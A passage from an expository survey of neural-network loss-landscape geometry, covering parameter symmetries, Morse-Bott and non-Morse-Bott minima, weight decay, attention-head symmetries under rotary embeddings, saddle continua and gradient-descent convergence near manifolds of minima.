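(UG)(VG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = UGG⁻¹Vᵀ = UVᵀ,

where G⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The invertible matrices form a group called GL(r), which has dimension r².

If M has rank exactly r, the solutions of UVᵀ = M form a single orbit. Fix one solution (U, V). The first factor of any solution has columns that span the column space of M, so it equals UG for some invertible G, and the second factor must then be VG⁻ᵀ. The solution set is not compact, because taking G = cI with c large makes UG arbitrarily large. It has two connected components, one with det G > 0 and one with det G < 0. For r = m = n = 1, these are the two branches of the hyperbola uv = M.

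Cooper's argument does not cover this loss in general, because the rows of the Jacobian are dependent when r is less than both m and n. The Jacobian has one row for each of the mn entries compared between the two matrices, but the minimum set has codimension (m + n)r − r², which is then smaller than mn. The loss is still Morse-Bott at these minima. A direction (A, B) lies in the kernel of the Hessian when AVᵀ + UBᵀ = 0. This implies that A = UK and B = −VKᵀ for some r × r matrix K, and these are exactly the directions tangent to the orbit.

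### What one spare neuron does

A third kind of freedom exists only when a network has more units than it needs. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied networks of the form Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i and aᵢ its outgoing weights. Suppose that r is the smallest number of units that can fit the data exactly, and that the solution with r units is unique up to their order. The minima of the r-unit network are then r! isolated points.

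With one extra unit, a solution can give that unit zero outgoing weight, which leaves its incoming weights arbitrary. The extra unit can also copy another unit's incoming weights and share that unit's outgoing weight in any proportion. Alternating between these options lets two units trade places. A spare unit with zero outgoing weight first takes on the incoming weights of a working unit. The outgoing weight then shifts gradually to the spare, until the working unit has none left and becomes the new spare. The function stays the same throughout, and repeating the process can put the units in any order.

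One spare unit is enough to connect all r! minima. With three working units and one spare, the solutions form 60 affine subspaces, 24 with an idle unit and 36 with a duplicated one. Şimşek and colleagues show that one spare unit per layer connects all the permuted minima in networks with several hidden layers.

The joined set, which they call a manifold, is not strictly one, because the subspaces cross wherever an idle unit has the same incoming weights as a working one. This does not conflict with Cooper's theorem, since labels that a smaller network can produce are not generic.

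Connected minima can still be hard to find. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks of width 5 on data from a network of width 4, and only a fraction of 50 random starts reached a global minimum. Networks of width 45 reached one consistently. This may be because, by their count, the subspaces of critical points inherited from smaller networks greatly outnumber the subspaces of global minima when there are few spare units, and the reverse is true when there are many.

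### How weight decay cuts an orbit down

Weight decay distinguishes between points of an orbit that the original loss treats alike. Add ½ε(|U|² + |V|²) to the matrix loss. If S = GGᵀ, the squared lengths along an orbit are

|UG|² + |VG⁻ᵀ|² = tr(UᵀU S) + tr(VᵀV S⁻¹).

When U and V have rank r, exactly one S minimises this sum. After the corresponding change, the factors are balanced, meaning UᵀU = VᵀV. But S determines G only up to right multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. This reduces the symmetry group from GL(r) to O(r), the group of rotations and reflections. O(r) has dimension r(r − 1)/2 and is compact, since no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value.

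The penalty also reduces each singular value of the product by ε, or to zero if the value was smaller than ε. For the two-weight network, r is 1 and O(1) contains only 1 and −1, so weight decay left it with just two minima, each with product 1 − ε.

The curvature is the same at every point of a compact orbit of this kind. Rotating the hidden coordinates rotates the full weight vector and preserves the penalised loss, so it also preserves the Hessian's eigenvalues. On the hyperbola, by contrast, the normal curvature x² + y² ranges from 2 upwards.

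Deep linear networks, which multiply L matrices together, behave in much the same way. In *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) proved that for almost every target, all minimisers of the regularised loss have the same product, and each layer then has the same norm at all of them. A strong enough penalty makes the best product zero, and with three or more layers the change to zero is abrupt. For example, with three scalar weights, a target m, and the loss (m − w₁w₂w₃)² + ⅓(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²), the best product is 0 for positive m below about 0.877 and jumps to about 0.44 as m passes that value. With two weights, the best product grows continuously from zero.

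*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) gives every critical point of this loss in closed form. At a critical point, each layer is a diagonal matrix, padded with zeros, multiplied on each side by an orthogonal matrix, so every family of critical points is compact. With three or more layers, the loss can have local minima that are not global.

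*Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), by the same three researchers, determines when these families are well behaved. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, an error bound holds around every critical point, including saddles, unless the product of the penalty coefficients takes one of finitely many exceptional values. The bound implies an inequality that amounts to a Łojasiewicz exponent of ½. Since the regularised loss is a polynomial, it is then Morse-Bott at every critical point by Feehan's theorem.

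Their example of an exceptional value, cut down to two weights x and y, is

(xy − λ)² + λ(x² + y²) = λ² + λ(x − y)² + x²y².

The origin is the only critical point, and along the line x = y the loss rises from its value there only as x⁴. This penalty strength is the smallest at which the product xy is zero at the minimum. With a slightly weaker penalty the loss would have two separate minima, and with a slightly stronger one it would have a single nondegenerate minimum.

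### Queries and keys in an attention head

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain pairs of linear maps with no nonlinearity between them. An attention head determines how much each position in a text draws on every other position. It turns the vector x at one position into a query W_Q x and the vector x′ at another into a key W_K x′. Both are lists of r numbers, where r is the head size. The score for the pair is the dot product

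(W_Q x)·(W_K x′) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K x′.

The query and key weights affect the attention scores only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so they have the same symmetry as the factorization UVᵀ. For any invertible G, replacing W_Q by GW_Q and W_K by G⁻ᵀW_K leaves every score unchanged. With head size 64, the orbit has 64² = 4,096 dimensions. Adding weight decay restricts the symmetry to orthogonal G, which form a group of dimension 64 · 63/2 = 2,016.

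The head's value and output matrices, which determine what one position passes to another, have a separate group of symmetries of the same dimension. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, recall a theorem that these two groups and the reordering of heads give all the symmetries of an attention layer, provided all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product W_QᵀW_K.

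Many current models also use rotary position embeddings, which break most of the query–key symmetry. They group the r coordinates of queries and keys into r/2 planes, and at position t they rotate the j-th plane through the angle tθⱼ, with a different frequency θⱼ for each plane. If R(τ) is the matrix that rotates every plane through τθⱼ, the score between positions t and s becomes

xᵀW_QᵀR(s − t)W_K x′.

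*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the symmetries that remain under rotary position embeddings. Replacing W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ′W_K preserves all attention scores exactly when ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every relative position τ. Setting τ = 0 gives Λ′ = Λ⁻ᵀ, and substituting this back gives R(τ)Λ′ = Λ′R(τ), so Λ′ must commute with every rotation.

If we treat each plane as the complex numbers, R(τ) multiplies the j-th coordinate by exp(iτθⱼ). If the frequencies differ, a matrix that commutes with R(τ) cannot mix the planes, and within each plane it can only rotate and rescale by multiplying by a nonzero complex number. The commuting matrices therefore have two real dimensions per plane, or r in total, which is 64 instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues proved that no further query–key symmetry exists under generic conditions, and *Multi-Head Self Attention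 is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the same count.

Weight decay then fixes the scale in each plane, as it does for the two-weight network, and only the angle remains free. A head of size 64 has 32 independent angles, so the orbit is a 32-dimensional torus. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) also identifies this torus.

| Symmetry | Orbit without weight decay | Orbit with weight decay |
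|---|---|---|
| Rescaling one rectified linear unit | unbounded, dimension 1 | a point |
| Two linear maps through r coordinates | unbounded, dimension r² | compact, dimension r(r − 1)/2 |
| Queries and keys, head size 64 | unbounded, dimension 4,096 | compact, dimension 2,016 |
| The same with rotary embeddings | unbounded, dimension 64 | torus, dimension 32 |

The torus depends on several conditions. The planes must rotate at different frequencies, because two planes with the same frequency could mix. The usual frequencies, which run from 1 down to about 0.0001, are all different. If a model rotates only some of the coordinates, any invertible matrix can still act on the others. The penalty must also weigh the two coordinates of a plane equally, and neither the queries nor the keys may vanish in any plane. Weight decay is usually applied separately from Adam's gradient step, so it does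 not exactly minimise a penalised loss.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix, so they must also share any change of coordinates. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* counts one set of free numbers per group. With rotary embeddings, a layer with 32 heads of size 128 in 8 groups has 8 · 128 = 1,024 free query–key dimensions, compared with 32 · 128² = 524,288 for a plain layer of 32 heads. Rotary embeddings do not affect the value and output matrices.

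Bento and Seabra used the value–output freedom to reduce the accuracy lost when weights are rounded to a few bits. Rounding is not invariant under rotation, so the loss is smaller at some points of an orbit than at others. They trained rotations that spread out large values, including one in the network's other blocks that has to remain as an extra step at run time. On the small language model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, rounding the weights to four bits gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 in an otherwise identical run without them. Without rounding, both models scored 9.56. Equal scores are what one would expect of points on the same orbit, though the test text was only 2,048 tokens long.

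### Penalties that isolate the minima

The form of a penalty determines whether it can remove the continuum of minima entirely. *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of Loss Functions* (Bottman, Cooper and Lerario, 2023) studies the penalty Σ εᵢθᵢ², which gives every weight its own coefficient. If the activation and the loss are smooth, the regularised loss is a Morse function for almost every choice of coefficients, whatever the architecture.

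At critical points where no weight is zero, the reason is short. Setting the gradient to zero gives

εᵢ = −(∂L/∂θᵢ)/(2θᵢ) for every i.

The right-hand sides define a map from weights to coefficients, and the critical points are the weights that this map sends to the chosen ε. Differentiating shows that the map's Jacobian is the Hessian of the regularised loss with each row multiplied by a nonzero number. By Sard's theorem, almost every ε is a regular value, so the Hessian is invertible at these critical points. Bottman and colleagues use a general theorem by Lerario that also covers critical points where some weights are zero.

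Plain weight decay, which uses a single coefficient for all weights, preserves any rotational symmetry of the loss, as it did for the sphere loss. Any critical point that the rotation moves therefore still belongs to a continuum of critical points. Bottman and colleagues prove that such continua occur in linear networks with weight decay when the hidden layers have at least two units and are at least as wide as the input and output, the best linear fits are not constant, and the penalty is small. They conjecture that weight decay does make the loss Morse for feedforward networks with nonlinear activations.

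That conjecture does not extend to transformers. An attention head is nonlinear, but it takes a plain dot product of its queries and keys, so the orthogonal orbits (or tori, with rotary embeddings) persist under weight decay. They would not persist if every weight had its own weight-decay coefficient.

A third penalty, the product of the squared norms of all the layers, does not even make the loss Morse-Bott. Cooper's 2020 paper describes critical points of deep networks where the weights of the output layer and two hidden layers are zero, and the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The loss would need a (d − 1)-dimensional family of critical points to be Morse-Bott there, and it does not have one. The product penalty is of sixth order near these points, so it leaves the Hessian unchanged.

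### A random target and no redundant units

Minima can also be isolated when the loss has no penalty term. Benning and Dereich (2025) prove this in *In almost all shallow analytic neural network optimization landscapes* for networks with one hidden layer, an analytic activation and one output, using the squared error averaged over a distribution of inputs. They draw the function to be learned at random from a Gaussian distribution broad enough to vary in every direction.

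Their theorem divides the parameters into two domains. A parameter is efficient if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function, and redundant otherwise. With probability one, the loss is a Morse function on the efficient domain, so every local minimum there is isolated. The redundant domain has a lower dimension, and no local minimum in it is isolated.

Cooper's theorem and this one describe different situations. Inputs that fill a region impose infinitely many constraints, and the network almost surely cannot compute a random function exactly, so the lowest loss is positive. Efficient parameters also exclude idle and duplicated units. The network with three hyperbolic-tangent units therefore has a six-dimensional manifold of minima when fitted to four points, but only isolated minima among its efficient parameters when fitted to a random function on an interval. If two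 units are enough to compute the target, all the network's zero-loss parameters are redundant, and neither theorem describes how the loss curves around them.

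## When a network's minima are not Morse-Bott

When the two-weight network's target is 0 instead of 1, the loss is ½(xy)², and its minima are the two coordinate axes. This is half the earlier example x²y², so it fails to be Morse-Bott only at the origin, where the axes cross. For a small positive target m, the minima form the hyperbola xy = m. Its points nearest the origin are (√m, √m) and (−√m, −√m), where the normal curvature is 2m. The origin is a saddle with eigenvalues m and −m and loss ½m². As m shrinks to zero, the hyperbola's two branches close in on the saddle, the normal curvature at their nearest points and the saddle's eigenvalues and loss all go to zero, and the saddle becomes a minimum.

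### Linear networks with a low-rank target

A deep linear network multiplies its input by matrices W₁, …, W_h, and its loss is ½|W_h ⋯ W₁ − M|² for a target matrix M. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) study the set of all tuples (W₁, …, W_h) whose product W_h ⋯ W₁ is a given matrix in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*. The cross is this set for two 1 × 1 layers whose product is zero.

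The largest rank the product can have is r, the smallest of the input, output and hidden widths. If M has rank r, the solutions form a smooth manifold and the loss is Morse-Bott there. This follows because the derivative of the product has its maximal rank at every such solution, as *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) shows.

If M has lower rank, the solution set always has singular points. When M = 0 and there are at least two layers, any list of layers with at most one nonzero matrix is a solution, so the solution set contains every coordinate axis. If the set were a smooth manifold at the origin, its tangent space there would be the whole parameter space, so it would fill a neighbourhood of the origin. But most parameters near the origin give a nonzero product. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi reduce every other low-rank target to this case.

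Two 2 × 2 layers have eight weights. When the layers' product is zero, the formula of Trager and colleagues gives the Jacobian rank as 2·rank(W₁) + 2·rank(W₂) − rank(W₁)·rank(W₂).

| Ranks of the two layers | Dimension of the family | Jacobian rank | Morse-Bott? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 3 | yes |
| 2 and 0, in either order | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 1 and 0, in either order | 3 | 2 | no |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

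In the first two rows, the dimension and the Jacobian rank add up to eight. The families in the last two rows are where the larger ones meet. The solution set therefore consists of one piece of dimension 5 and two of dimension 4. For deeper networks, the number of pieces and their dimensions are hard to work out, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found formulas for the codimension and number of the largest pieces. Neither depends on the order of the layer widths. They call these networks "mildly singular" because the learning coefficient takes its largest possible value, half the codimension.

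Targets that make the solution set non-smooth also make it connected. Trager and colleagues proved that the solution set for a target of rank r has 2^b connected pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width r. The hyperbola, for example, has two. For a target of lower rank, the solution set is always connected, as the cross is.

### One neuron's work done by two

Luo and colleagues work through a nonlinear example with six parameters. Inputs x have two coordinates, and the network computes

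a₁ exp(w₁·x) + a₂ exp(w₂·x).

The labels come from a single neuron, ā exp(w̄·x), with ā ≠ 0. Exponentials with different weight vectors are linearly independent, so the network can reproduce the target on all inputs in only three ways. Both neurons can have input weights w̄ and output weights satisfying a₁ + a₂ = ā, which gives a line of solutions. The first neuron can equal the target while a₂ = 0 and w₂ is arbitrary, which gives a plane. Exchanging the neurons gives a second plane. The line meets each plane in one point.

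Each training example contributes one row to the Jacobian, the gradient of the output:

(exp(w₁·x), a₁ exp(w₁·x) x, exp(w₂·x), a₂ exp(w₂·x) x).

On the line, the Jacobian row for an example x is exp(w̄·x) times (1, a₁x, 1, a₂x). Apart from the common factor, each entry is a constant multiple of 1, x₁ or x₂, so the Jacobian has rank at most 3 however many examples there are, and the Hessian has a kernel of dimension at least 3. On the plane with a₂ = 0, if w₂ ≠ w̄, the row contains the four independent functions exp(w̄·x), x₁ exp(w̄·x), x₂ exp(w̄·x) and exp(w₂·x). Four generic examples then give rank 4, so the kernel has dimension 2, the same as the plane.

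The two extra flat directions on the line come from moving the neurons apart. Shift w₁ by β/a₁ and w₂ by −β/a₂. The first-order changes in the output cancel, which leaves

½ (ā/(a₁a₂)) (β·x)² exp(w̄·x) + terms of third order.

The output error is quadratic in β, so the loss is quartic. Adjusting the other parameters can cancel only errors of the form exp(w̄·x) times an affine function of x. With five generic examples, these adjustments never remove the whole error, so the Łojasiewicz exponent is ¾.

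With four examples, whether there are other zero-loss parameters near the line depends on where the inputs lie. If one input is inside the triangle formed by the other three, (β·x)² agrees with an affine function at all four only if β = 0, and there are no other zero-loss parameters near the line. If the four inputs are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, agreement is possible for two directions of β. Two surfaces of zero-loss parameters then cross along the line, just as the two axes, where ½(xy)² is zero, cross at the origin. At most points on these surfaces, the network fits the four examples but computes the wrong function on other inputs.

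With three generic examples, the loss is Morse-Bott near all the perfect solutions. These solutions lie inside a smooth three-dimensional manifold of parameters that fit the examples, and the shape of the loss does not distinguish them from the manifold's other points. The irregularity appears only once there are enough examples to begin to determine the target.

### How many examples separate the perfect solutions

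The general theorem of Luo and colleagues concerns a network of width m, inputs with p coordinates, and a target that needs only m₀ neurons. To find a branch of perfect solutions, sort the neurons into groups with equal input weights. Each group contributes separately to the codimension of the branch and to the Jacobian rank that many generic examples produce:

| Group of k neurons with equal input weights | Codimension | Jacobian rank | Equal when |
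|---|---|---|---|
| Together replace one target neuron | 1 + kp | 1 + p | k = 1 |
| One idle neuron | 1 | 1 | always |
| Nonzero output weights that cancel, k ≥ 2 | 1 + (k − 1)p | 1 + p | k = 2 |

Luo and colleagues state the condition in terms of partitions, but it can also be stated in terms of neurons. Given enough training examples, the loss is Morse-Bott at almost every point of a branch if exactly one neuron represents each target neuron and every spare neuron is either idle on its own or cancels exactly one other spare neuron. Otherwise, the loss is Morse-Bott nowhere on the branch. For example, with three neurons and a one-neuron target, one branch has two copies of the target neuron and an idle neuron, and another has one copy and a cancelling pair. Both branches have dimension p + 1, but only the second meets the condition.

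A branch with r groups has codimension r + (m + m₀ − r)p, and that many examples are enough to separate it from solutions that fit the data but are not perfect. Separated means that almost every point of the branch has a neighbourhood containing no zero-loss parameters outside the branch. For the two-neuron network, the thresholds are 4 for the planes and 5 for the line. Four examples are also enough for the line in the triangle case, so the threshold is sufficient but not always necessary. If the network has spare neurons, every threshold is below the number of parameters, m(p + 1). With more examples than parameters, only perfect solutions have zero loss for almost any choice of inputs.

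The proof assumes an analytic activation whose Taylor series at zero has a nonzero constant term, infinitely many odd powers and infinitely many even powers. The exponential meets these conditions. The hyperbolic tangent is an odd function, so it does not, but almost any horizontal shift of it does.

Gradient flow that starts close enough to a typical point of a separated branch converges to a perfect solution. On a Morse-Bott branch, it converges exponentially fast. On the others, it generally approaches along the kernel of the Hessian, and the distance in the steep directions shrinks like the square of the distance in the flat ones. Near the line of shared solutions, the separation β falls like 1/√t and the loss like 1/t². *Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares* (2025) notes that the Morse-Bott property and its equivalents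 have been used to explain why Newton-type methods converge quickly near non-isolated minima. That explanation does not apply to branches that are not Morse-Bott. The theorem also does not establish whether training from a random start comes near any perfect solution.

### Are real labels generic?

Cooper's theorem implies that the minima form a smooth manifold for generic labels. Luo and colleagues study non-generic labels. Both results are correct, and people can reasonably disagree about which one describes a trained network.

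The best argument for the generic picture is that real labels contain noise. The lists of labels that a smaller network can fit exactly have zero volume in the space of all label lists. A network that reaches zero loss on noisy labels uses its spare neurons to fit the noise, so they are not idle or duplicated, and the branches above do not exist for that data set.

The case against it starts from the aim of training, which is to learn a rule that holds beyond the examples. If a smaller network could express that rule, the weights of a network that has learned it are close to one of the singular branches. Noise does make the minimum set smooth, but only on a very small scale. In the two-weight network with a small target m, the sublevel set at any loss above ½m² is a single connected region around the cross. For an optimiser that stops at such a loss, the smooth hyperbola is effectively no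 different from the cross.

I would not expect one answer for all networks, but the loss at which training stops is a reasonable guide.

Cooper's theorem describes the minima at scales well below the noise level, but the singular branches describe the landscape better at scales well above it. This holds even though no point on those branches is an exact minimum for the noisy labels.

The loss can still be Morse-Bott when a smaller network can produce the target. In *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026) study networks with one input, one output, one hidden layer and the activation zⁿ, trained on a non-constant affine target over an interval. They prove that the loss can reach zero exactly when the network has at least n hidden neurons. For the cubic activation, every global minimum has at least three working neurons with different pivots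 (the ratio of a neuron's bias to its input weight). The outputs are cubic polynomials, which have four coefficients, and three different pivots are enough for the weights to change all four independently. The Jacobian therefore has rank 4 at every global minimum, and the loss is Morse-Bott there even when the network has far more than the three neurons it needs. Unlike extra exponential neurons, which can add new functions to the output when their weights move apart, extra cubic neurons keep the output within the four-dimensional space of cubics.

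With fewer than n neurons there is no global minimum. A single cubic neuron can approximate x by ((1 + εx)³ − 1)/(3ε), which equals x + εx² + ε²x³/3. As ε goes to zero, the loss also goes to zero, but the output weight grows without limit.

### Manifolds of saddles

At positive loss, duplicated neurons produce continua of critical points for any labels. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen et al., 2025) starts from a construction by Fukumizu and Amari. The construction begins at a critical point of a small network and replaces one neuron, with input weights w and output weight a, by two copies with input weights w and output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The network's output stays the same. The derivative of the loss with respect to each new output weight equals the old one, and the derivatives with respect to the copies' input weights are the old ones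 times γ and 1 − γ. The old derivatives are zero, so the new ones are zero for every γ, and the resulting critical points form a line.

To find the curvature, move the copies apart by β/γ and −β/(1 − γ), as in the exponential network. If eᵢ is the output error on example i and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the loss changes by

β·Bβ / (2γ(1 − γ)), where B = a Σᵢ eᵢ σ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

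up to higher-order terms. If B has eigenvalues of both signs, the line consists of saddles. If B is positive definite and the small network was at a nondegenerate local minimum, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima and those outside are saddles. If B is negative definite, it is the other way round. In all three cases, if B is invertible, the line is Morse-Bott except at γ = 0 and γ = 1. At zero loss every eᵢ is zero, so B is zero too, and this is why the line of shared solutions in the exponential network was degenerate.

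Martinelli and colleagues trained networks of one to five hidden neurons on a function of two variables to see how often training stops on such a line. Without biases, 10 to 30 percent of runs ended on a stretch of local minima with duplicated neurons. With biases, almost all of these stretches disappeared.

At γ = 0 or 1, one copy is idle and the line meets other critical points. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches*, show that an idle neuron can take any input weights w for which Σᵢ eᵢσ(w·xᵢ) = 0, because the derivative with respect to its output weight is zero only when this holds. When the loss is positive, every such point is a saddle, because moving w slightly off this set leaves the loss unchanged but makes the gradient nonzero, so the loss takes both lower and higher values arbitrarily close to the point. In their example, a single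 exponential neuron fitted to four points has a critical point with loss ⅔. In a network of width m, the critical points that compute the same function form several connected branches, each of dimension m − 1.

The cubic network has continua of local minima as well as saddles. For the target x on the interval from −1 to 1, its non-global local minima all compute (7/5)x³, the best multiple of x³. Neuron i contributes kᵢx³, where the kᵢ sum to 7/5. Ibragimov and colleagues proved that such a point is a local minimum exactly when one kᵢ is positive and all the others are negative. For width h, these minima form a family of dimension 2h − 1. Computing the Hessian gives h + 2 positive eigenvalues, which matches the codimension, so the non-global minima are Morse-Bott too. They turn into saddles where one of the negative kᵢ rises to zero.

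Under squared error, every local minimum of a linear network's loss is global, but the network has continua of saddles. According to *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (2018), the saddles form an algebraic set of positive dimension, and the loss at a critical point is half the sum of the squares of some of the target's singular values. In *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) organise these critical points along a set they call the critical thalweg, a thalweg being the line of lowest points along a valley. The set consists of the product matrices Z for which no matrix B gives BZ a lower loss than Z, and it contains the product matrix of every critical point.

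Lejay and colleagues use the thalweg to prove that every local minimum is global, assuming only that the input data matrix has full column rank. Earlier proofs also required the target to have full rank or distinct singular values. The new proof covers the low-rank targets whose solution sets cross themselves, so these crossings do not create bad local minima. In their experiments, gradient descent soon entered the thalweg and followed it past the saddles towards the global minimum.

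### What a near-zero eigenvalue can show

The obvious way to test whether a trained network's minima are Morse-Bott is to count the positive Hessian eigenvalues and compare the number with the codimension of the solution set. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) applies the generic count of N positive and d − N zero eigenvalues to shallow networks. For the exponential network with five examples, this would give five positive eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue. On the line of shared solutions, the Hessian actually has three positive and three zero eigenvalues.

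On paper, the Hessian's zero eigenvalues are easy to tell from its nonzero ones, but a computer returns small numbers instead of exact zeros. Even an exact zero does not prove that the manifold of minima extends in that direction. For example, the Hessian of x² + y⁴ at the origin has a zero eigenvalue in the y direction, but the origin is the function's only minimum.

The opposite mistake is also possible. On the plane where the second exponential neuron is idle, let w₂ be at distance δ from w̄. The loss is Morse-Bott there, but exp(w₂·x) differs from a combination of the other three functions in the Jacobian by only order δ². The smallest positive Hessian eigenvalue is therefore of order δ⁴. At δ = 0.01 it is around 10⁻⁸, which most numerical tests would count as zero.

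Sometimes there is no minimum nearby at all. Martinelli and colleagues found channels that run alongside the saddle lines, in which two neurons' input weights approach each other while their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. The difference between the two neurons then acts like a derivative, and in the limit the pair computes

cσ(w·x) + (v·x)σ′(w·x),

which no finite setting of the two neurons reproduces in general. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but extremely slowly. Training reached such channels from ordinary random starts on every data set they tried, more often when the target function was rough. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue in a channel is very close to zero, and the largest is bigger than at minima with finite weights. Anyone looking only at the loss and the eigenvalues would probably take the channel for a flat minimum.

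A weak direction is easier to detect in the Jacobian than in the Hessian, because at zero loss the Hessian's eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the Jacobian's singular values. A singular value of 10⁻⁴, for example, can correspond to an eigenvalue of about 10⁻⁸. Another check is to take a small step along the doubtful direction, minimise the loss over the remaining parameters, then double the step and minimise again. The excess loss grows by a factor of about 4 if the growth is quadratic and about 16 if it is quartic, and it stays at zero along a manifold of minima.

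### Rectified linear units

The Morse-Bott definition needs a Hessian, which a network with rectified linear units may not have at its minima. The smallest example is a network with input 1, target 0 and loss ½(a·max(w, 0))². Its minima are all points (a, w) with w ≤ 0, together with the half-line where a = 0 and w > 0. At a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the curvature in w is a² on one side and 0 on the other, so there is no Hessian. The PL inequality still holds near that point for any μ below a², even though the minima there form a half-plane with an edge, which, like the filled square earlier, is not a manifold in the sense of the definition.

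Between the kinks, where no example switches a unit on or off, the squared loss is a polynomial in the weights, so all the earlier tests apply. With target 1 in the same small network, every point with w < 0 is critical and has loss ½, so gradient descent cannot leave this region. The region is open, so every direction is tangent and the Hessian is zero, which makes the loss trivially Morse-Bott there.

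Averaging over a continuous distribution of inputs smooths the kinks, but duplicated neurons still cause degeneracy. Suppose several units together reproduce one target unit, and their weight vectors move apart by a small amount β while their sum stays fixed. The output changes only for inputs that switch on some of the units and not others. These inputs are a fraction of order |β| of the total, and their squared error is of order |β|², so the loss grows like |β|³. Gradient flow on a cubic loss reduces |β| like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023) proves this rate for a network of two or more such units learning a single one. Without the extra units, the loss falls exponentially. Cubic growth corresponds to a Łojasiewicz exponent of ⅔. A loss with three continuous derivatives could not have this exponent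 at a minimum where PL fails.

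## How optimisers converge to a continuum of minima

When minima form a continuum, "training converges" can mean that the loss approaches its lowest value, that the distance from the parameters to the set of minima goes to zero, or that the parameters converge to a single point of that set. These are equivalent near a nondegenerate isolated minimum, but on a continuum each is stronger than the one before.

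The loss can converge to its minimum while the points stay away from the minima. The function eˣy², for example, has the x-axis as its set of minima. If a point moves left forever along the line y = 1, its loss goes to zero, but it stays at distance 1 from the minima. Points can also approach the set of minima without converging to any one minimum. Suppose the minima form the unit circle, and at step k the point has radius 1 + 1/k and its angle increases by 1/k. The points approach the circle and the steps shrink to zero, but the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound, so the points go round the circle forever. Rebjock and Boumal cite functions on which gradient descent itself accumulates at a continuum of points.

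### Gradient descent under the PL inequality

The PL inequality rules out both kinds of behaviour for gradient descent near a minimum. Suppose that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L near a minimum p, and take steps of size 1/L, so that x_(k+1) = x_k − ∇f(x_k)/L. Taylor's theorem then gives

f(x_(k+1)) ≤ f(x_k) − |∇f(x_k)|²/(2L).

Write e_k for the excess loss f(x_k) − f_S. By PL, |∇f(x_k)|² is at least 2μe_k, and therefore

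e_(k+1) ≤ (1 − μ/L) e_k.

The excess loss e_k shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, which is called linear convergence because it is linear on a logarithmic scale. PL implies quadratic growth, which gives dist(x_k, S) ≤ √(2e_k/μ), so the distance to S also converges to zero linearly.

The third claim follows from a bound on the length of the path. Step k has length |∇f(x_k)|/L, so the loss falls by at least half the product of the gradient's length and the step's length. Moreover,

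√e_k − √e_(k+1) ≥ (e_k − e_(k+1))/(2√e_k),

and PL says that |∇f(x_k)| is at least √(2μe_k). Combining these, the length of step k is at most

(4/√(2μ)) (√e_k − √e_(k+1)).

When we add up the steps, the square roots cancel in pairs, so the whole path has length at most 2√(2e₀/μ), twice the earlier bound for gradient flow. A sequence whose steps have finite total length converges. The gradient is zero at the limit, so by PL the limit is a minimum.

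This also removes a circularity in the argument, which used PL at every iterate although PL holds only near p. If the first iterate is close enough to p, e₀ is so small that the whole path is too short to leave the neighbourhood where PL holds.

Rebjock and Boumal note that PL is necessary for gradient descent to converge linearly. On x⁴, for example, the method converges only at a rate of 1/√k.

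### The circle and the torus

For the circle loss ¼(|x|² − 1)² with two weights, the gradient is (|x|² − 1)x. It points along the radius, so gradient descent never changes the angle. With step 0.1 the radius r becomes

r − 0.1(r² − 1)r.

Starting from r = 1.2, the radius falls to 1.147, 1.111, 1.085 and 1.066 in the first four steps. The first step multiplies the error r − 1 by 0.736, and in later steps this factor approaches 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, where 0.1 is the step size and 2 is the normal curvature. The other eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero on the circle and does not affect this factor.

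A step size of 0.5 gives faster convergence. The limiting factor is then 1 − 0.5 · 2 = 0, and the radius goes from 1.2 to 0.936, 0.994 and 0.99995. Gradient descent roughly squares the error at each iteration here, even though the Hessian is singular at every minimum.

With step size 1, the factor that multiplies the error at each step tends to −1, so the iterates alternate between the inside and outside of the circle. Two steps change a small error e to about e − 16e³, so after k steps the error is about 1/(4√k). *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026) proves the same 1/√k rate in a more general setting when the step size is exactly 2 divided by the largest curvature, and confirms it in experiments on factorising a 2 × 2 matrix into three layers.

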